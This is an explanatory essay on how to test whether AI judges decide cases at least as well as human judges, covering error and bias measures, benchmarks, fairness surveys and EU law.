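# Whether AI Judges Can Be Shown to Perform at Least as Well as Human Judges

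## What an automated judge is and how it decides a case

An automated judge is an AI system whose output settles a legal dispute or question without a human deciding it afresh. Legal scholars were already debating the idea in the 1970s. It became a practical matter with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. Senior judges disagree about how good such systems will be. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that programs will decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges". Lord Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, speaking weeks later as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, did not expect AI to equal human judges and lawyers "any time soon, if ever". Vos was discussing routine disputes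 and Briggs the role of judges and lawyers as a whole, so both could turn out to be right. Before handing over decisions, a court would need evidence about how well AI decides that particular kind of case.

A small contract claim illustrates what that evidence would have to cover. In June 2026, Wandsworth County Court in London awarded a freelancer £7,000 in unpaid fees for HR services to a hospitality business, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). She had used Garfield AI, a law firm that works through AI, to prepare her court papers, but the court decided the case in the ordinary way, after a hearing. In a similar but hypothetical case, an automated judge would decide the claim on the documents alone. The file would contain a two-page contract, four invoices, some forty emails, and a defence in which the business says the work was late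 and poor and asks for £2,000 back. The system would have to determine who owes what and explain why.

### The tasks inside a judgment

Deciding that claim involves several tasks. The judge has to find the facts, such as whether the freelancer delivered the staff handbook in March, as one of her emails suggests, or in May, as the business maintains. The judge also has to choose the rule. English law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into a contract for services, but this contract may contain a stricter clause about deadlines. Next, the judge has to apply the rule, which means deciding whether a handbook with two outdated sections falls short of reasonable care. The law may give the judge discretion on some points, such as the interest on the debt. Finally, the judge has to give reasons, because the losing party will want to understand the result and an appeal court may have to check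 it.

The mix varies greatly between kinds of case. An account published by Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, describes a debt procedure in Kazakhstan in which the judge weighs no evidence, applies no case law, and checks only that the debt exceeds a set amount and that the debtor had proper notice. Vos regards the calculation of personal injury damages as close to mechanical, once a machine has access to the relevant recent decisions. Deciding where a child should live is much less mechanical than either of these tasks.

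A system can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. If experimenters give it an agreed set of facts, a good score is evidence that it can choose and apply rules, but little evidence that it can find facts. The American law professor Eugene Volokh separates the two for this reason in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes to assess an AI judge's legal rulings by how persuasive they are, but wants a different test for its findings of fact. He also expects that a decision without reasons would not be credible, and that an AI judge would have to write opinions.

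### Assisting, drafting and deciding alone

Courts can give AI three different roles. In the most modest, AI summarises long files, finds case law or checks drafts for mistakes, and a judge still makes the decision. For example, a US federal appellate judge consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

AI can also draft a decision that a human then signs. Volokh distinguishes software that writes up the result a judge has already chosen from software that also proposes the result. Briggs considers an AI system that works through the whole case and writes the first draft of the judgment, while the judge approves its plan and reviews the text. He doubts that this would meet the public's expectation of a human judge, and he worries about how a career of reviewing drafts would affect judges' skills.

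Finally, AI can decide alone, so that its output takes effect unless someone appeals. A court would need proof that the system performs at least as well as a judge before using it this way. Some cases belong in this category even though a judge signs the decision. In the Kazakh procedure, software produces a draft within a minute of receiving the material. A judge who signs such drafts without working through them has not made a fresh decision, and the software is effectively an automated judge. Outsiders may find this hard to detect. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell without obvious errors such as invented citations. Brazil's rules, as Briggs describes them, let judges choose whether to disclose their use of AI but require the court's internal system to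 log it.

Evidence of how well an AI performs in one role does not show how well it would perform in another. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, points out that a tool may predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions, because judges are free to disregard it. Conversely, a drafting tool may look excellent because a competent judge catches its mistakes.

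Proof of equal performance would not settle whether courts should use an automated judge. Vos notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in justice systems, and finds it very difficult to say whether a machine could be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under the European Convention on Human Rights. Briggs thinks the choice belongs to the public, who may accept a robot judge for a dispute over a second-hand kettle but refuse one when their home or liberty is at risk.

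By December 2026, courts in several countries were using AI for assistance and drafting. In October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers England and Wales, promised that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Estonia had gone further for small claims of up to €8,000, automatically issuing computer-generated orders based on information the parties supply, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026) at Oxford. Private arbitration was moving faster. At least one start-up was offering to automate the arbitrator's work, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025).

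### How a language model produces a judgment

A person first assembles the input, which consists of instructions followed by the case material. In a typical example, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model how it thinks a US, English or Irish court should decide, then gives it the facts, a summary of the legal issue, and each side's arguments. Here someone else has already found the facts and identified the issue. The freelancer's file would be messier, since the emails contradict each other. If a file is too long for the model to take in at once, other software has to select or summarise passages, and a bad selection can lose the case for one party.

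Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the developers had the model predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text and adjusted its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve the predictions. Further training rewarded answers that followed instructions and scored well with human raters or automatic checks. To write a judgment, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the judgment is finished. The model may also have a search tool for looking up statutes and cases, and the search results are added to the text. The model has no separate store of correct outcomes, so it produces the words "the claim succeeds" in the same way as the rest of the judgment.

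Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, two runs on the same file can end differently. Suppose the text has reached "The claim is", and the model gives "allowed" a probability of 0.7 and "dismissed" 0.3. If the software draws in proportion to those numbers, the freelancer wins about 70 runs in 100. A setting called temperature, written T, changes the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the chance of "allowed" becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and as T approaches zero, that chance approaches 100%. Even then, small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied. In a real judgment, the runs often diverge much earlier, for instance over how to read one email, and the conclusion follows from that reading. Lowering the temperature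 makes the answer more repeatable, but it doesn't make the merits of a close case any clearer.

The wording of the input can also change the result, because every probability depends on all the text that came before. Reordering the two sides' arguments or rephrasing an allegation can shift the outcome, and so can changing the instructions. In a country with erratic judges, for example, asking how a court *should* decide may produce a different answer from asking how it *would* decide. In litigation the parties write much of the input, some well and some badly, so a test that uses a single tidy version of each case leaves out some of the variation that an automated judge would meet in practice.

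Models also differ in how much they write before giving a ruling. Until late 2024, most began their answers immediately. An older model that put the ruling first settled the outcome within a few tokens, and any reasons that followed had to fit it. Users could partly avoid this by asking for step-by-step reasoning. Developers have since trained models to work through problems at length in writing before they answer, largely by rewarding them on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. In the freelancer's case, a model might list the disputed dates, compare each with the emails, try out the best argument for the business and correct a sum before starting the judgment. Newer models still produce text one token at a time, and their rulings can still vary between runs. But a finding about an older model, whether good or bad, is weak evidence about a newer one.

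The law professor Eric Posner, whose 2026 lecture is the subject of the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, objects that it is unclear whether a model's stated reasons actually drove its decision. He also sees a gap between official and real reasons in human judging. Volokh thinks the method should not matter if the opinions are reliably sound. Part of the disagreement can be tested. If a model gives late delivery as its reason, a tester can change the delivery date in the file, run the model again and see whether the outcome changes. If it does not, the stated reason probably did not drive the decision.

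### How a risk score differs

American criminal courts have long used a simpler kind of software, the statistical risk score, which turns a few recorded facts about a defendant into a number. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about release before trial, uses nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. Logistic regression estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. COMPAS, a better-known commercial tool, seems to work similarly, although its owner has published little about it.

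In an invented example, defendants with no risk factors miss their court date one time in ten, so their odds of missing it are 1 to 9. An earlier missed date doubles the odds, and a pending charge multiplies them by 1.5. A defendant with both has odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. That defendant is "high risk" if the court sets the threshold at 20%, but not if it sets it at 30%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that the choice of threshold is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the data.

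The score is a function f(X) of the recorded facts X, while a judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things that are not in the data, such as a defendant's expressions of remorse, and ε for distractions such as the judge's fatigue. A language model falls between the two. It can take account of a letter of apology in the file, which a nine-factor score cannot, but irrelevant phrasing in the letter may also influence it, and it has no information about the courtroom beyond what someone put into the input.

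The larger difference is that a risk score only predicts an event, such as whether a released defendant will come to court, and that prediction can later be checked. It doesn't find facts, choose a rule or give reasons. A language model can do something resembling all three, but its decision can't be checked in the same way, because nothing that happens later will show whether the freelancer deserved her £7,000.

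### Error, noise and bias

To compare judges with machines, we need terms for the ways decisions can go wrong. Suppose five judges each sentence the same offender on the same file, and a panel of experts has decided that the right sentence is 24 months. The panel's answer is the reference standard, meaning whatever the people scoring the decisions treat as correct.

| Judge | Sentence (months) | Error against the panel's 24 | Distance from the judges' average of 30 |
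|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | −6 | −12 |
| B | 24 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 30 | +6 | 0 |
| D | 36 | +12 | +6 |
| E | 42 | +18 | +12 |

Error is the gap between a decision and the reference standard. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in cases that call for the same result. In this example, it is the spread of the five sentences around their own average. Bias is error in the same direction across many cases. These judges are on average six months too harsh, and if the same is true with other offenders, they have a bias of six months.

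The average of the squared errors is 108, which is the sum of the square of the bias (36) and the average squared distance from the judges' own mean (72). Squaring gives large errors more weight, so judge E's single error of 18 months counts three times as much as three errors of six months combined. An automated judge that gave this offender 30 months on every run would have no noise, and its average squared error would be 36, a third of the judges' figure. But if it has the same bias in other cases, every offender will serve six months too long, whereas the human judges would give some offenders the right sentence or a lenient one. An overall average error can also hide unequal treatment, because six months too many for one group and six too few for another group of the same size cancel out.

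The same holds for claims that a court either allows or dismisses. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, two independent runs disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the model always takes the likelier word, the runs never disagree, but they all allow the claim even if it should have been dismissed.

Noise is easier to measure than bias because it requires no reference standard. The five sentences differ from one another whatever the right one is, but the measured bias depends on the sentence the panel settles on. If the panel had settled on 36 months, the same five judges would have been six months too lenient on average, and so would the machine.

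## What standard an automated judge should have to meet

Even if a court could measure every error an automated judge makes, it would still have to decide how many to tolerate. Most proposals compare the system with human judges, since they make mistakes too. But "human judges" could mean the average judge, the median judge, the best judges, or the one who would actually hear a particular case, perhaps two years from now. A system can do better than one of these and worse than another. The explanation that follows assumes for now that somebody can tell a right decision from a wrong one.

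### Which human judges to compare it with

Suppose ten judges share a court's small claims equally. Eight of them get 8% of their cases wrong, and the other two get 28% wrong. The average error rate is 12% and the median is 8%. An automated judge that gets 10% wrong is better than average but worse than eight of the ten judges. If it took over all the claims, the court would make 100 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 120.

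The average is therefore the natural benchmark for a court that wants fewer wrong decisions overall. It also suits a litigant who doesn't yet know which judge she will get. If the court assigns cases at random, the switch cuts her risk of a wrong decision from 12% to 10%.

The median is a harder standard to meet in this example, because the two weak judges don't affect it. One argument for using it is that the court could retrain those two judges. If they improved to 8%, the automated judge would be worse than all ten. A comparison with today's average gives the system credit for outperforming weak judges whom the court might have improved in another way. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky has suggested that AI may already decide cases more accurately than human judges. Hasday (2025) notes in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that Unikowsky left it to law professors to build a benchmark comparing AI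 with the median judge.

Volokh argues that the system shouldn't have to match the best judges, though some people would want it to. He cites the American legend of John Henry, a railroad worker who raced a steam drill and won. The railroad replaced its workers with drills anyway, because it couldn't hire a whole team of John Henrys. A court can't put its best judge on every case either, so if it rejects a system for falling short of that judge, most litigants will go before someone less able. Volokh does adjust the benchmark to the post, and would compare a candidate for the US Supreme Court with experienced appellate judges, whom a president might otherwise appoint, rather than with the average trial judge.

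For many litigants, the realistic alternative to an automated judge is a long wait or no decision at all. India's courts had more than 56 million cases pending in June 2026, according to the blogger rawveg (2026) in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. Suppose 1,000 people have good claims, and 400 of them give up because of the cost and delay. Human judges decide the other 600 and get 92% right, so 552 people receive what they are owed. An automated judge that rules within a week gets only 88% right, but if all 1,000 people use it, 880 succeed. However, a quick and cheap court also attracts bad claims. If another 1,000 people file claims with no merit, the same error rate would make 120 defendants pay money they don't owe.

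Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs unpaid creditors against people who wrongly lose. Hasday argues that American civil procedure has almost always put accuracy first, giving it up only where a small gain in accuracy would cost too much. Writers on automated judges have instead tended to ask whether the systems are "accurate enough" to make human judges a poor use of money. Hasday expects little agreement on that question if the systems are materially less accurate than judges, but a more accurate system could avoid the trade-off.

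Another reason to be careful with delay as a comparator is that when a government underfunds its courts, waits grow longer and a mediocre automated system can more easily look like an improvement. A fair assessment would report accuracy and access separately, and would estimate what the same money could achieve if the court spent it on more judges.

### How a good average can hide a bad result

The average can also hide a difference between groups. In the invented figures below, one case in ten involves a litigant who has no lawyer and writes in a second language.

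| Cases | Number | Errors by human judges | Errors by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other litigants | 900 | 90 (10%) | 63 (7%) |
| No lawyer, second language | 100 | 10 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 88 (8.8%) |

The automated judge makes fewer errors overall, but litigants in the smaller group are two and a half times as likely as before to suffer one. The same problem can arise with types of case. If most of a court's cases concern unpaid invoices, a system that handles those well might have a low overall error rate even though it does badly on disputes in which the emails contradict each other.

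A court could respond by requiring the system to match human judges within each important group and type of case. That standard would also help the court decide where to use the system. If human judges kept the 100 difficult cases and the automated judge took the rest, the total would fall to 73 errors, fewer than either would make alone. This works only if the court can recognise the difficult cases before anyone decides them.

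### Volokh's test

Volokh proposes a practical way to compare AI judges with human judges, which he calls the modified John Henry test. The test reflects his view that a system's method doesn't matter if its results are sound, as with a machine that diagnoses diseases reliably.

In the test, a program and perhaps ten average performers do the same tasks, such as deciding ten cases. If the results can't be measured objectively, a panel of perhaps ten experts assesses everyone's work without knowing which performer is the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. The panel doesn't have to be unanimous, but a cautious organiser could require a supermajority.

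For legal rulings, the experts assess how persuasive each opinion is. Volokh imagines a program that writes the best argument for every possible result and then adopts the most persuasive one. He reasons that if this argument convinces the panel, the panel has concluded that the result is correct. But a skilful writer might persuade experts of a wrong result, which is a problem for any evaluation based on reading the opinions.

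Volokh also describes giving the program authority gradually. It would begin by drafting opinions for judges. If judges consistently found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, the court could let it decide cases by itself, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner.

The test gives the program and the humans identical work, and it prevents the experts from marking down an opinion because a machine wrote it. But it measures average quality, so the system in the table could pass it. A panel that saw ten typical cases would see only one from the smaller group. It would also usually miss rare but terrible mistakes. A program that makes such a mistake in 1% of cases has a 90% chance of making none in ten cases (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times).

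### Reasons to demand more than the average

One reason for a stricter standard is that a single system may decide all of a court's cases. Suppose parliament passes a new law on late payment, and each of 100 judges has an independent 5% chance of misreading it. On average, five judges will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 15 will do so is below one in 10,000. If an automated judge with the same 5% chance misreads the law, it will get every affected case wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but a very large number of errors is far more likely. Disagreement between human judges also tends to produce appeals, which expose a misreading.

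One advantage of an automated judge is that a court can correct a known mistake everywhere at once. Testers can also look for mistakes in ways that don't work with people. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who observes that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one.

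The standard should also depend on whether the parties consented. Two businesses that agree to automated arbitration can accept a higher risk of error for a quicker, cheaper decision. Volokh sees arbitration as a place to try out such systems. A defendant in a public court usually has no such choice. Some arbitration is also voluntary only in name, for example when an online shop's terms of sale require it. Someone who can't refuse the automated judge has a stronger claim not to be left worse off by it.

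The size of the errors also matters, because a judge that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm. If the 100 mistakes by human judges in the table cost the losing side £500 each, the total harm is £50,000. If 80 of the automated judge's 88 mistakes also cost £500 each, but the other eight cost £10,000 each because people wrongly lose their homes, the total is £120,000.

These arguments don't all support a demand for higher average accuracy. A system that makes 5% fewer errors can still misread a new law in every case where it applies. Keeping some cases with human judges protects better against that, and a separate limit makes more sense for grave errors. For a court that people can't avoid, a reasonable minimum would be that the system matches the average accuracy of the judges it would replace, both overall and in each main group and type of case, and makes no more grave errors than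 they do. Parties who freely agree to use the system could accept a lower standard.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Some critics would reject an automated judge that met any of these standards. Baseball has had a similar argument. A radar system has called balls and strikes in the top minor league, and Hasday reports that nobody disputes that it is more accurate than human umpires. Umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Several sportswriters still opposed the machines, and one thought the game was better off with the mistakes.

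In law, the most developed objection of this kind is in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024). He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in existing texts. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. A truthful answer would be that certain words tend to follow certain other words, which gives Tom no reason to pay. A human judge who explained her ruling by saying she had missed lunch would also give him no reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a legal decision must rest on reasons that at least attempt to justify it, and that any AI that works by correlation lacks such reasons, even if its decisions are indistinguishable from a good judge's.

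Volokh would accept an automated judge that gives good reasons for its decision, even if those reasons don't explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that this is not enough, because in many cases there is no right answer until a court has given one, so the result is right partly because of the process that produced it. People can defend in advance a process that weighs reasons, but he doesn't think they can defend one that matches patterns.

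One reply is that a human judge's decisions come from neurons, which don't weigh reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers this the wrong level of description, because the weighing takes place in conscious thought. But next-token prediction may also be the wrong level for describing a language model. A recent model writes out arguments before it rules, and its ruling depends on them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies that an algorithm has a higher level of this kind. But he also says his argument doesn't require two systems that function identically to differ, because he believes judges and machines function differently. That makes the dispute partly empirical, since a tester can change a fact in the file and see whether the outcome changes as the stated reasons imply. If it does, that wouldn't prove the system decides *for* those reasons in his full sense, but it would weaken the comparison with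 the monster.

A related objection rests on the legal duty to give reasons. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on a justification for the particular case that a human judge has written and can defend, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). On this view, accuracy across many cases can't replace giving reasons in each case. The best answer is that a losing party mainly needs reasons she can challenge and an appeal court can review, and a language model can write those. Common-law juries decide guilt without giving any reasons. De Oliveira's requirement that the author be human needs a separate defence, though it may well describe current law. Volokh himself expects the United States would have to amend its federal and state constitutions before it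 could have AI judges.

Others base a right to a human decision on how courts ought to treat people. Chen and colleagues trace this idea to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought adjudication is distinctive because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine can't respond to reasons, their participation is empty. Jeremy Waldron adds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. The law professor Aziz Huq counters that human judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". People who wait years or never reach court don't get to take part either.

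A possible compromise is to automate the first decision and allow an appeal to a human judge, which *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls an important safeguard. Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that this would work because he sees no reason why any loser wouldn't appeal, in which case the human judge must either decide everything again or, if overworked, approve what the machine wrote. That probably overstates the problem for small claims, since an appeal takes time and effort and some losers will accept that they were wrong. A pilot study could measure how many losers appeal, but it would be harder to establish whether the appeal judges look at each case afresh.

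Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, objects that AI lacks empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", as Scottish Legal News reports in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). He considers a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses part of the work. His objection matters more in criminal sentencing or a custody dispute than in a claim over an unpaid invoice that a judge would decide on the documents. Human judges also vary in how much empathy they show, so AI should again be compared with the judge a litigant would probably get. Sumption also predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human being, and researchers have tested a similar claim.

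### What surveys have found about fairness

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with Americans. In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 people one story about a man called John Smith. In one version he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, in another he asked for bail on a drugs charge, and in a third he faced between five and fifteen years in prison for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could understand how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

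The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision by 0.31. The averages below follow from the researchers' regression results.

| Case | Human decision-maker | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Sentence | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

The kind of case affected perceived fairness more than the kind of judge did. Participants thought an algorithm that refused bail was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though the stories differed in other ways too. The gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges did not differ significantly across the three cases. But the experiment was too small to rule out a noticeably larger gap for sentencing, which is where Sumption's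 argument implies it would be.

In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. This time participants rated the human judge 0.58 points fairer than the algorithm. A hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision another 0.30, so an algorithm that offered both was rated about as fair as a human who offered neither. But both changes raised human judges' ratings by similar amounts. If a court already gives hearings and clear explanations, an automated judge that does the same will still seem less fair than a human one.

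The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to put his case. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and having a voice for only 2%. These percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions that Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't verify. Still, the story had described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, but participants tended to think the algorithm was less accurate. Good evidence of performance might therefore close part of the gap, although the experiments didn't test that.

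Other surveys show reluctance too. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people seeking parole, and 42% found it acceptable, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The same review describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that compared AI and human judges directly. Participants generally preferred human judges and saw AI judging as riskier and less permissible. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than members of the majority group did.

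None of this shows how someone who had lost a real case would react. The participants in Chen's experiments read about a stranger's case, before most people had used a language model. In the hearing before the algorithm, John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, whereas a current model could ask him questions. All of these studies were also American. The findings support the direction of Sumption's prediction, but a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale falls well short of a wholesale refusal to accept decisions from a machine.

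Perceived fairness is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Chen and colleagues warn that a designer could raise fairness ratings with long hearings that never affect the result, or with soothing but untrue explanations. A court should want evidence both that an automated judge decides well and that people will accept it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems used in courts as "high-risk", which places extra duties on the companies that make them and the bodies that use them. The category includes AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must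 remain a human activity.

These duties, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this part of the high-risk category, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

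From then on, developers will have to design high-risk systems for human oversight and test them against measures and thresholds that the developers set beforehand. The systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level in the instructions. The Act does not require a system used in court to be as accurate as a judge. A developer could comply by reporting that its system agrees with a reference standard in 85% of cases, even if no one has measured whether judges agree with it in 80% or 95%.

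The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. One of the exceptions covers decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. That exception doesn't depend on how the system's accuracy compares with a human's.

International guidance mostly assumes that a human will decide. UNESCO's guidelines for courts place human judgement at the centre of judicial decisions, as CADE reports in *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, so a threshold for letting a machine take over would not fit them. Their 15 principles include transparency, security, auditability and human oversight, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. The firm also cites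 a survey in which 44% of people working in justice systems already used AI tools, while only 9% had received training.

Court rules that mention accuracy tend to be about the accuracy of a particular piece of text. The Caribbean Court of Justice, for example, can ask people who use AI in their cases to explain how they checked its output, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Checks like these can catch an invented citation, but they don't measure how often a system reaches the wrong result.

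Litigants may also have little recourse against a judge who informally lets AI make a decision. A US court ruled that judicial immunity, which protects judges from being sued over their decisions, covered a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI for an order, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026).

A comparative standard could still emerge in Europe. The AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, and a benchmark for AI systems used in courts could include the scores of human judges on the same cases.

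## How to tell whether a judgment was right

The error rates in the previous section depend on knowing which decisions were wrong, and in most cases nobody can know that for certain. An appeal court might disagree with the judge who decided the freelancer's claim, but it has the same emails to read, and its view prevails because it has the last word. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that his court was infallible only because it was final.

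People also mean two different things by a "correct" decision, as *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) explains. On a procedural view, a decision is correct if it applies the law properly to the evidence in court, so a jury should acquit a guilty person when the evidence is weak. On an "omniscient" view, the correct decision is the one an impartial observer would reach with complete information. If the freelancer did deliver the handbook in March but can't prove it, a judge who finds against her on that point is right on the procedural view and wrong on the omniscient one. The procedural view is a fairer test of an automated judge, which has only the file to go on, but the freelancer will care more about what happened.

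Some cases have a clear answer. Hasday calls a case determinate if all judges would agree on it after reviewing all the evidence. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, someone who drives an ordinary car through the park has broken the rule. Judges might disagree about a child's toy car because they interpret the rule differently, or about whether a particular car ever entered the park because they read the evidence differently. Hasday describes three ways to show that a machine is more accurate than human judges. Everyone concerned may accept that it is more accurate, the machine may do better on a stated measure, or it may follow a process that people have reason to trust more than a single judge.

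### What a consensus requires

Hasday gives a formula for when people should all be able to accept that a machine is more accurate. Out of 100 cases, let A be the number of clear ones and B the number of doubtful ones. Human judges get a share C of the clear cases wrong, and the machine gets a share D wrong. Hasday then makes the assumption least favourable to the machine, which is that it gets every doubtful case wrong while the humans get them all right. The machine makes A × D + B errors and the humans make A × C, so the machine still comes out ahead if

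A × (C − D) > B

In his baseball illustration, 95 of every 100 pitches are clear. Umpires get 8% of those wrong and the machine gets none wrong, so it avoids 7.6 errors. That is more than the five it could add by getting every doubtful pitch wrong. Now suppose 70 of every 100 cases in a court are clear and its judges get 10% of those wrong. Even a machine that never misjudged a clear case would avoid only seven errors, and it could add up to 30 in the doubtful cases. At that human error rate, at least 91 cases in 100 would have to be clear for the errors avoided to outnumber the doubtful cases.

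Few courts have such a mix, because lawyers choose which disputes to bring, and the ones they bring are more often doubtful. Hasday suggests that asylum cases, foreclosures and patent applications may come closer to baseball, where an umpire has to call every pitch the batter doesn't swing at.

Baseball also had to settle what counts as a strike. The written rule describes a three-dimensional zone, but umpires usually don't call a strike when a pitch only clips the bottom of the zone's front edge. For the 2026 season, Major League Baseball (MLB 2025) defined the zone for its automated system as a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Cameras can measure that almost perfectly. A court can't replace a standard like "reasonable care" with a similarly measurable definition without changing the law.

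Despite a consensus on accuracy, Major League Baseball (MLB) didn't automate every ball-and-strike call. Umpires still decide first, and each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. MLB said players strongly preferred this to full automation. Players made 10,557 challenges during the 2026 regular season, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

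That 54% is not the umpires' error rate, because players challenge only the calls they think are wrong. In spring training in 2025, they challenged 2.6% of called pitches and won 52% of those challenges, so the system corrected about 1.4% of calls. If umpires were still getting around 8% wrong, most of their mistakes stood. Players also challenged more often when the stakes were high. With three balls and two strikes, when the next call ends the batter's turn, they challenged 6.9% of called pitches but won only 44% of those challenges. Appeals against judges have similar weaknesses as a measure of error, since losers also consider the stakes and the cost when deciding whether to appeal.

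### What a comparison requires

Without a consensus, supporters of a machine can try to show that it beats human judges on a particular measure. Hasday breaks this argument into three steps. People must agree on the legal aim of the decision, a measure must exist of how well a decision serves that aim, and the machine must do better than human judges on that measure.

In criminal sentencing, the first step fails because punishment, deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation can call for different sentences. Contract law passes the first step because lawyers broadly agree that a court should give effect to what the parties intended, but Hasday sees no way to measure how well a judge has done so. Bail decisions come closest to passing all three steps because courts can count missed hearings and new arrests, although critics dispute every step even for bail. For other cases, Hasday proposes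 measuring how often higher courts agree with the machine and with human judges, which makes the higher court the reference standard.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between two deciders can also provide an estimate of accuracy, even if neither of them is the reference standard. Suppose each gets a share p of cases right, every case has two possible outcomes, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Therefore

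agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the two deciders agree in 80% of cases, then p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × 0.8 − 1)), or about 0.89. The equation has a second solution, 0.11, because two deciders who are usually wrong also agree often. Choosing 0.89 requires assuming that both do better than chance.

Spencer applied this reasoning to juries. In 290 American criminal trials from 2000 and 2001, the presiding judge told researchers what verdict they would have given without a jury. The judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had found 80% agreement in a study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s, and *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* describes the two rates as essentially the same. Spencer estimated that juries were right in 89% of the older trials and 87% of the newer ones, which means that about one verdict in eight in the newer trials was wrong. The newer trials came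 from four places, two of which the researchers had picked for their high rates of deadlocked juries, so their results don't describe American juries in general.

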